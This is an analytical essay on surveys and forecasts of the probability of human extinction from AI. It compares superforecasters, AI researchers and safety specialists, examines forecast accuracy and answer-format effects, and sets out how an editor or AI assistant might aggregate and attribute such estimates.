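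Something similar may be happening at the evaluator METR. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which people estimated how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents typically said that AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied. METR thinks this may be because they remembered earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them.

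Anthropic's staff works at least as closely with AI, but has much bolder expectations of it than the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares surveys of the company's staff and of American adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives sample sizes of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults and dates the surveys to August 2026.

| | Anthropic staff | US public |
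| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Say that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The first row is the fairest comparison because both groups were judging the same thing. The other two rows partly reflect the groups' different jobs, since AI can do more of a software engineer's work than a nurse's or a plumber's.

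The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today, according to the Korean summary. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The staff expect AI to improve faster, but both groups seem to have the same theory of how it affects jobs.

Their experience may justify this, since they use AI constantly and some of them see models before release. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and its staff gain financially if they are right. Like Field's survey, this one can't separate these explanations. Its questions were about abilities and jobs, so the 91% doesn't measure how many staff expect a catastrophe. Someone could expect AI to win a Nobel Prize by 2030 and still think it will remain under human control.

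METR's staff and Anthropic's staff may have different expectations because they know different things. METR's employees have learned from their work how easily people overestimate the help they get from AI, while Anthropic's employees can watch new models improve. Both are forms of expertise, but they push expectations in opposite directions. An editor who gives extra weight to the people "closest to the technology" still has to decide which kind of closeness matters.

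### Following people into the field

The most direct way to find out whether study or selection explains the specialists' worry is to ask people for their estimates before they enter the field and again for several years afterwards. Fellowships in AI safety would be a convenient place to start. Applicants could give a probability of extinction before learning whether they had a place, and researchers could then follow both those who got in and equally qualified applicants who didn't. A programme with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lot, which would make the comparison fair.

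Suppose applicants to a fellowship on AI risk give a median 20% chance of catastrophe before anyone is accepted, while machine-learning researchers in general give 5%. Two years later, the median is 25% among those who got in and still 20% among those who didn't. The new specialists are now 20 points above other researchers, but 15 of those points were there before the fellowship began, and only five came from joining it. If the applicants had instead started at 5%, and only those who got in had risen to 25%, joining the field would explain the whole gap.

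Even then, the new specialists might have been copying their colleagues rather than learning from evidence. To check, the researchers could also ask for predictions that can soon be tested, such as whether the next models will try to deceive their evaluators. If the specialists get better at these predictions the longer they work in the field, and rejected applicants don't improve, the specialists are learning something true about AI from their work.

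The study would also have to follow people who leave and ask them why. If specialists who lower their estimates tend to quit, the average estimate among those who remain will rise every year even if none of them changes their mind. The study would have to follow machine-learning students too, because some of the most worried may leave before they publish anything, and surveys of conference authors would miss them.

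## Whether anyone can forecast an AI catastrophe

Weighing specialists against forecasters only makes sense if at least one of these groups can do better than guess the chance of extinction from AI. Sceptics say neither can, because nobody is an expert on the probability of something that has never happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

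They object to governments relying on forecasts of AI catastrophe to restrict what people may do, because a government owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, anyone would ask for the evidence before acting on it. They don't mind people making forecasts of AI catastrophe, or companies using them.

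### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, or whether people could control it.

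Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory, which can work even for events nobody has seen, such as extinction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often much larger ones should happen. Physicists use data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on what companies and governments do.

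That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons that participants in the 2022 existential risk tournament gave for their estimates, and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. The estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

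### Kahneman and Klein's conditions

People can have good judgement without being able to explain it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgement, though Kahneman was famous for documenting errors in human judgement and Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices are reliably linked to particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

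| Task | Regular environment? | Prompt, clear feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commanding firefighters | Yes, fires in similar buildings develop in similar ways | Yes, often within minutes |
| Forecasting an AI system's test score a year ahead | Partly, since recent trends often continue | Yes, within a year |
| Forecasting extinction from AI by 2100 | Nobody knows, because it has never happened and the technology keeps changing | No |

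Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a frightening forecast persuades governments to adopt safeguards that work, the catastrophe won't happen and the forecast will look wrong. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. A RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), points out that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up development.

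Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, whereas many participants in the forecasting projects spent weeks on written arguments. But a long argument can contain a mistake that only data would expose. Evaluators can provide data on some steps, for example by testing whether a model hides what it is doing. There is no data to check the final step, from a dangerous AI system to the death of everyone.

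### How hard it is to spot a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record on other questions is very weak evidence that a forecaster can predict rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a figure below 1%. If the true chance of an event is one in a million, G overstates it by a factor of 10,000.

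The true probabilities in their example are evenly distributed between 0 and 100%, so G's flaw affects one question in a hundred. Even on those questions, it raises G's average Brier score (lower is better) by only about 0.00003, a difference that luck easily hides. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

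The number is so large because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores differently. Tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions, which cancels out most of the luck. Suppose F and G both forecast 800 events whose true chances range evenly from 0 to 1%. About four will happen, but G's answers imply eight, and that difference will usually give F the better score. If only one question in a hundred is about an event this rare, the tournament needs about 80,000 questions, which is still far fewer than a trillion.

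In practice the sceptics are still right. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions of all kinds, but distinguishing a forecaster who says "one in 10,000" from one who says "one in a million" would take tens of thousands of questions about very rare events. Someone who did well on those questions might still be bad at forecasting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, whose members often worry about AI. This overlap is a weak reason to distrust the tournament's superforecasters, since only 9% of them had ever attended an effective altruism meetup.

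### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
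| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four tests. On the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95, and the other group's 8.6% gives 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have given 0.25.

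The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would be right only if the results were independent. All four probably happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

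The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about their own field, and optimism happened to be right about AI.

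Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters could not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. For short-run questions at least, an editor should prefer a group's median to one famous person's estimate.

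The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions were more or less worried about 2100. It divided participants into four bands by accuracy and compared the bands' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the first three years of results don't show that either the worried or the unworried are better forecasters. Even a strong correlation would have been limited evidence about a forecast for 2100, which covers a period about 26 times as long and an event unlike any in the test.

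The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress affect one part of the question, because the sooner powerful AI arrives, the more time there is before 2100 for something to go wrong. But even when both groups had to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was six times the superforecasters'.

### Forecasts for 2025

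People who worry a great deal about AI have done fairly well at predicting AI test scores a year ahead. The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Three quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, and half expected such machines by 2030.

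| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
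| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on research tasks and mathematics, too optimistic about software, and too pessimistic about hacking and computer use. They were much worse at predicting how AI would affect the world outside the tests. Revenue was almost twice their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of their forecast. A forecast of extinction depends on many such effects, so skill at predicting test scores is limited evidence of skill at predicting a catastrophe.

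The superforecasters answered different questions more than two years earlier, so this review can't show that worried people forecast better than superforecasters. Within the group, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

On one question closer to catastrophe, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that forecasters underestimated how much AI can help non-experts make such weapons. But the outcome depended on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, and in the laboratory trial of summer 2025, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than beginners without it. So people can agree that the forecast was wrong and still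 disagree about how dangerous the models are.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually allow a fairer comparison because its experts and superforecasters answer the same questions. Its organisers don't seem to have published any accuracy scores yet.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

Changing the format of the answer can shift people's estimates of a small probability far more than any expert's argument has. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5%, or 1 in 20, among people who answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million among those who had to complete the phrase "1 in X". Among eight billion people, the first estimate implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

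The comparison changed more than the format, because people who answered in the "1 in X" format also saw the odds of some rare events, such as a death from lightning. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some readers attributed most of the drop to the format, and others to the examples. People usually see percentages in election forecasts, where most numbers lie between 5% and 95%, so they may write 1% to mean "hardly any chance". They see "1 in X" odds for lotteries, where one in a million is a familiar number.

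The second answer isn't necessarily closer to the truth. In the tournament, both superforecasters and experts put the risk of extinction from natural causes alone at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, and they had the geological record to guide that estimate. The public's figure of 1 in 15 million for all causes combined is 600 times lower, so it is probably much too low.

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% a thousandfold, it would become about 1 in 260,000. Different wordings had a much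 smaller effect in the surveys of machine-learning researchers, a doubling from 5% to 10%, but those surveys always asked for percentages.

Karger, the institute's research director, said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. Until they do, the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% in a survey may reflect the answer format as much as what people believe. An estimate of 20% is less likely to have this problem, because people are used to percentages of that size.

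The format of a probability also affects how readers understand it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some people take 1 in 700 to be a greater risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. It recommends giving a probability in more than one form, such as "5%, or five in every 100". Even a clear number can mean different things to different people. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

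### Whether governments can do without the guesses

As Grace pointed out, a government deciding what to do about AI is relying on somebody's guess anyway. Karger similarly argues that people at a legislative hearing on AI risk are already assuming that the risk is big enough to discuss, and that if somebody writes down a probability, others can say why they think it is wrong. He compares recording these probabilities to the surveys of economists' inflation forecasts that have run since the 1960s. Economists soon find out what inflation was, however, so the comparison is a good reason to record forecasts of extinction, but not to trust them as much as forecasts of inflation.

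Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about an unprecedented event when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can say confidently that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

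They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they pay little attention to reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Someone worried about AI could answer that developers are exposing everyone else to a danger without asking, and owe them a justification too. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

Another reply to the sceptics is that estimates from well-informed people can still inform a decision when they differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% in the sceptical group and 20% in the concerned group. A legislator who thinks each group equally likely to be right should act as if the risk were about 10%. Even a legislator who is 95% sure that the sceptical group is right should use 0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 ×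 20%, or about 1.1%, which is about nine times that group's figure. On this reasoning, a person can ignore the risk only if they are very confident that the concerned group is wrong.

The weakness of this argument is that anyone can raise the average by announcing a high number. If the legislator gave the 80% forecast of an alien landing a weight of 5%, it would contribute 4 percentage points to the average. The legislator therefore has to look at the concerned group's arguments for a reason to give it that much weight. The spread does show that informed people have failed to settle the question after months of debate, and a summary that gives only the median hides this.

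Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts of advanced AI to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to estimate how a particular policy would change the outcome. A legislator considering compulsory tests learns more from a forecast of a 2% risk without the tests and 1% with them than from a single figure of 2%. The forecaster who gave the single figure might have already assumed that the tests would become compulsory.

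### What later results could settle

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will have made another large mistake in the same direction, and their later dates for other AI milestones will deserve less weight. The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from people who don't. The results may change few minds about the probability of extinction, since even the best of the 2023 project's cruxes would close little of the gap.

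Smaller disasters would be more informative. If AI accidents that killed ten people became common, and some killed a thousand, researchers could start to estimate how often much worse ones would happen, as they do for asteroids using small impacts. They would have to be careful, because asteroids behave as they always have, while an AI system built in 2035 may fail in ways that no earlier one could.

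Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose someone today thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are equally likely to be the right probability of extinction by then. Survival has a 99.62% chance under the first estimate and a 97% chance under the second, a ratio of 1.03. If humanity survives, the person's confidence in the superforecasters' estimate should therefore rise from 50% to just under 51%.

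## How the choice of group changes a proportional summary

An editor who wants a single figure for what experts think about extinction from AI could start with four published medians.

| Group | Year | Answers | What respondents estimated | By when | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
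| AI experts in the existential risk tournament | 2022 | 29 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | 88 | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI-risk specialists at the Summit on Existential Security | 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The specialists' median is 66 times the superforecasters'. There is no standard way to combine such figures, but an editor might try these four methods.

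| Method | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight for each group | (5 + 3 + 0.38 + 25) ÷ 4 | 8.3% |
| Weight by headcount | (1,321 × 5 + 29 × 3 + 88 × 0.38 + 59 × 25) ÷ 1,497 | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Explained below | 3.7% |
| Equal weight, without the specialists | (5 + 3 + 0.38) ÷ 3 | 2.8% |

The highest result is three times the lowest, which shows only how much the result depends on the editor's choices. None of the results is an estimate of the risk, because the groups answered different questions.

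With equal weights, the 59 specialists account for 6.25 of the 8.3 percentage points. With headcount weights they account for about one point, because 88% of the people are machine-learning researchers. Headcount weighting favours whoever surveyed the most people. Grace and colleagues asked another 655 researchers a version of their question with a 100-year limit, and the median was again 5%. If the editor uses that version, the headcount result rises to 5.9%, only because there are fewer researchers to outweigh the specialists.

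A different problem with equal weighting is that somebody has to decide what counts as a group. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered nearly the same question as the researchers, and ten of its 89 members called themselves experts. Its median was about 50%, so adding it as a fifth group would double the average to 16.7%. If the editor used the answers the audience gave after the talk, about an hour later, the average would be 20.7%.

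### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 25% is odds of 25 to 75, or 0.333. The four medians in the table become odds of 0.0526, 0.0309, 0.00381 and 0.333. Their product is 0.00000207, and its fourth root, used because there are four groups, is 0.0379. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.0379 ÷ 1.0379, or 3.7%.

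Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds because a plain average hardly changes when a low estimate becomes far lower. The method also has a fairly good record. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, its average Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the plain average (lower is better). Both methods gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130, so whose forecasts were emphasised mattered more than which formula was used.

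*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the plain average of experts' probabilities rather than the geometric mean of their odds, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 10%, and a listener thinks that one of them is right but has no idea which. The listener should then believe 5.5%, the plain average, rather than the 3.2% that the geometric mean gives. The geometric mean can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the essay's example, three experts judge three events, exactly one of which must happen, and the method gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

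A reader replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The plain average is about 1 in 100, and anyone who trusted it would waste money on tickets. A single very high answer can therefore badly distort a plain average. A geometric mean can be badly distorted by a single very low answer. If a different answer format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% a thousandfold, the geometric mean of the four groups would fall from 3.7% to 0.7%, and the plain average would still be about 8.3%.

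Neither method is right if the experts have independent evidence, because the strengths of their evidence multiply, as in Goldman's formula. Suppose two experts start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, or odds of 3 to 1 against. Together, the evidence makes the odds 9 to 1 against, so the listener should go down to 10%, below both experts' estimates.

The four groups in the table are far from independent in that sense. The tournament's background reading on AI risk included seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. Its AI experts also included both machine-learning researchers and AI-risk specialists, so the editor is partly counting the same kinds of people twice. The editor is more like the listener who suspects that one expert is right but can't tell which. That favours the plain average, but only if the editor has some reason to think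 the four groups are equally likely to be right. Past accuracy doesn't provide better weights for the tournament's two groups, because the Forecasting Research Institute found them about equally accurate on short-run questions.

### Different outcomes and dates

The missing time limit in the researchers' question probably matters little, because the median was the same when the question set a 100-year limit. The inclusion of disempowerment may matter more, because the researchers and specialists could count a future in which people survive without control, while the tournament's participants could not. People in the AI industry often call their estimates "p(doom)", and Scribner points out that some of them mean literal extinction by this and others mean something broader.

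The specialists' question also covered every cause, not just AI. An editor could roughly correct for this using a result from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's members about catastrophes this century that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about 67% of that risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Applying those shares to the specialists' 25% gives 17% or 7.5%, which lowers the equal-weight average of the four groups from 8.3% to 6.3% or 4.0%. This correction may well be too large, because the specialists would probably attribute more of their 25% to AI than the panel's median expert would.

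The dates differ too. Hadshar notes that tournament participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The specialists answered more than three years later.

For a milder outcome, even the order of the groups can change. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Describing superforecasters as the group least worried about AI would therefore be wrong for this kind of harm.

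### The median researcher and the average researcher

The same 1,321 machine-learning researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The less worried half gave 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The more worried half contributed at least 13.7 points, so they gave at least 27.4% on average, which is higher than the specialists' median of 25%.

The choice of statistic also changes how unusual the specialists look. Their median is five times the researchers' median, but their mean, 34%, is only about twice the researchers' mean.

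Averaging medians does not give the average person's estimate, even with headcount weights. Suppose all 117 people from the tournament had answered 0%. The mean answer of all 1,497 people would still be (1,321 × 16.2 + 59 × 34) ÷ 1,497, or 15.6%, almost three times the 5.5% in the table of methods. It would therefore be a mistake to describe the 5.5% as "the average expert's estimate", although the arithmetic behind it is correct.

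### Disagreement within the groups

Estimates can vary far more within a group than medians vary between groups. In the tournament's public individual answers, excluding those of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Both ranges are much wider than the 66-fold difference between group medians.

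But the extremes exaggerate the disagreement that matters to most readers. Estimates of one in a million and one in a billion differ by a factor of a thousand, yet both mean that the event almost certainly won't happen. The middle half of each group's estimates is more informative. It ran from 0.25% to 12% among the tournament's AI experts, a 48-fold range, and from 14% to 50% among the specialists, less than a fourfold range.

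The order reverses when the spread is measured in percentage points. The middle half of the specialists' estimates covers 36 points and the AI experts' about 12, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. An editor could therefore describe the superforecasters as nearly unanimous or deeply divided, depending on whether the editor compares estimates in percentage points or as ratios.

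Whether the differences between two groups exceed those within them depends on which groups are compared. The AI experts' median is eight times the superforecasters', but within the middle half of the experts, the highest estimate is 48 times the lowest. A reader can therefore infer fairly little about a person's estimate from which of these two groups they belong to. The specialists and superforecasters are much easier to tell apart, because every specialist gave at least 5%.

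High estimates also come from outside the specialist group. Grace and colleagues found that one in ten of the 2,704 respondents to the 2023 survey's question about five long-run outcomes gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. That is about 270 researchers, while about 30 of the 59 specialists gave 25% or more on their own question. An article that attributed such estimates only to AI safety leaders would leave out most of the people in these two samples who gave them.

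Experts also disagree widely about questions with checkable answers. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. An average would hide that some of the panel expected this and others didn't.

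### Three accurate sentences

Most readers will see a sentence rather than a table. Each of these is accurate for its group:

- Forecasters with excellent records typically put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 below half of one percent.
- Half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.
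- Leaders in AI safety and related fields typically see a one-in-four chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100.

Someone who read only the first sentence might conclude that extinction from AI is a fringe worry. The second makes it sound like a serious but unlikely danger, and the third makes it sound like an emergency. The first also doesn't mention that the forecasters built their track records on short-term questions, and the third doesn't mention that the organisers invited people who already worked on existential risk.

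An editor can create nearly as large a difference by summarizing the same group's answers differently. Of the 1,321 researchers, 53% put the chance below 10% and 47% put it at 10% or more. The editor could accurately write either "Most AI researchers put the risk below 10%" or "AI researchers put the risk at 16% on average."

Headlines have differed in the same way. Karanam asked whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answered, "Our survey suggests not". Sandle wrote that AI researchers "sound alarm" over catastrophic risk, and that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The same researcher could have given both answers, because the first result was about researchers' greatest worry and the second was about the pace of development. The difference between the headlines therefore doesn't show that researchers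 changed their minds.

Scientific American reported that half of AI Impacts' respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, but its headline was that the survey exaggerates apocalyptic risks. Readers who read only the headline would have got nearly the opposite impression from those who remembered the figure.

### People, publications, disciplines or arguments

To divide an article in proportion, the editor must also decide what to count. Suppose the article has 1,000 words.

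If the editor counts researchers by their estimates, the view of the 47% who gave at least a 10% chance gets 470 words. Counting them by their greatest worry, using the University College London survey, gives existential risk 34 words, though both divisions are proportional to AI researchers' opinions.

Counting worries is more complicated when people can name several. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to choose three of 24 risks. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of the experts' lists but made up only about 9% of all choices, so it would get about 90 words in a 1,000-word article. Ranking the risks by severity would change the article again. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among the panel's top concerns but twentieth by severity.

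Counting publications gives more weight to people who write about the subject. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 20 are worried about extinction from AI and have each published five papers on it. The other 80 think the danger is negligible and have published eight papers on it in total, because they prefer to write about other things. The worried experts wrote 100 of the 108 papers, so their view would get about 93% of the summary, although only 20% of the experts hold it. Counting every machine-learning paper instead would leave almost no space for the subject, since most of those papers have nothing to do with extinction.

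Counting disciplines instead of people gives small fields as much space as large ones. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, had answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. In a 1,000-word summary divided by headcount, the think-tank staff would get 350 words and the economists 217, while equal shares would give both 250. Biologists and national security specialists would get nothing, because the panel has no category for them. Adding them as two more categories would cut each category's share to 167 words and bring in different dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology found that its national security respondents ranked misuse by adversaries first and automated disinformation second among AI threats to the United States.

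The article could also divide its space by the number of arguments on each side. Hadshar lists the main arguments that the tournament's teams recorded, about 20 for a higher risk and 13 for a lower one. One of the 13 is that millions of people live in remote places, and AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. One of the 20 is that AI might need to succeed only once. This division would give the case for a higher risk about 606 words, although at least three quarters of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% or less.

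This count depends on how finely the editor divides the arguments. The teams suggested nanobots, biological weapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and new technologies as ways AI might kill everyone. If the editor counts these as five arguments instead of one, the case for a higher risk gets about 649 words. Counting also gives a decisive objection the same weight as a weak one. Correcting for that would require the editor to judge the strength of each argument, which takes the expertise the editor hoped to get from others.

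## Whether an AI assistant can justify choosing one group

An editor who chooses one group of experts affects the readers of one newspaper, but a company that trains an AI assistant chooses for everyone who uses it, and few of them will know it made a choice. If a million people then repeat a survey figure the assistant gave them, a legislator may take this for wide agreement. By Goldman's formula, their agreement would add no evidence to the original survey, because they all got the number from the same place.

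A critic of such assistants could argue as follows:

1. An assistant should report expert opinion in proportion to its support.
2. Nobody can work out a proportion without a population of experts to count.
3. On AI catastrophe, every choice of population is contested.
4. So an assistant takes a side whenever it says "experts think".

Some people, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reject the first premise. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec* accused OpenAI of "bothsidesism" in the first version of its published rules for its models, and objected to letting a view's popularity decide how much attention it gets. Popular views can be wrong. In 2022, most forecasters, expert or not, expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. But if a user asks what experts think, an answer that hid how common each opinion was would mislead them. The premise is weaker when a user asks whether AI will kill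 everyone, because that user may care more about the arguments than about how many people accept them.

The choice of expert group matters little when all the plausible groups agree. An assistant can say that experts attribute global warming to human activity without choosing between climate scientists and Earth scientists in general, because more than nine in ten of both groups hold that view. But the groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI range from 0.38% to 25%, so the choice of group changes the answer.

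The third premise is true, but a choice can be contested and still be well justified. A court's ruling, for example, is not arbitrary just because the case was contested. The critic would have to show something stronger, that no choice of population is better supported than the others.

Even if all three premises hold, the assistant can often avoid the conclusion by naming the group. It can attribute a view to "half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question" without claiming anything about whose opinion ought to count. This still influences the reader a little, because the assistant mentioned those researchers and left out others.

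### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asks its models to describe significant views fairly, with attention to how well supported each one is. It also promises users "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and introduced this version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

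In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding which experts' views on extinction to count is one such case.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic prefers judgment to rules and wants Claude to weigh many considerations to reach "holistic judgments". It asks for balanced information on genuinely contested questions, without false balance where the evidence is clear. It also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where official scientific bodies disagree. Claude may therefore discount a group of experts, but Anthropic gives no test for deciding which one.

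Neither the constitution nor the 2025 Model Spec defines who counts as an expert in any field. This is understandable, because a definition that worked for medicine, history and AI would be hard to write. But a model that answers questions about expert opinion follows some pattern in choosing its experts, whether or not anybody intended it. If OpenAI knows the pattern, its promise of transparency seems to cover it.

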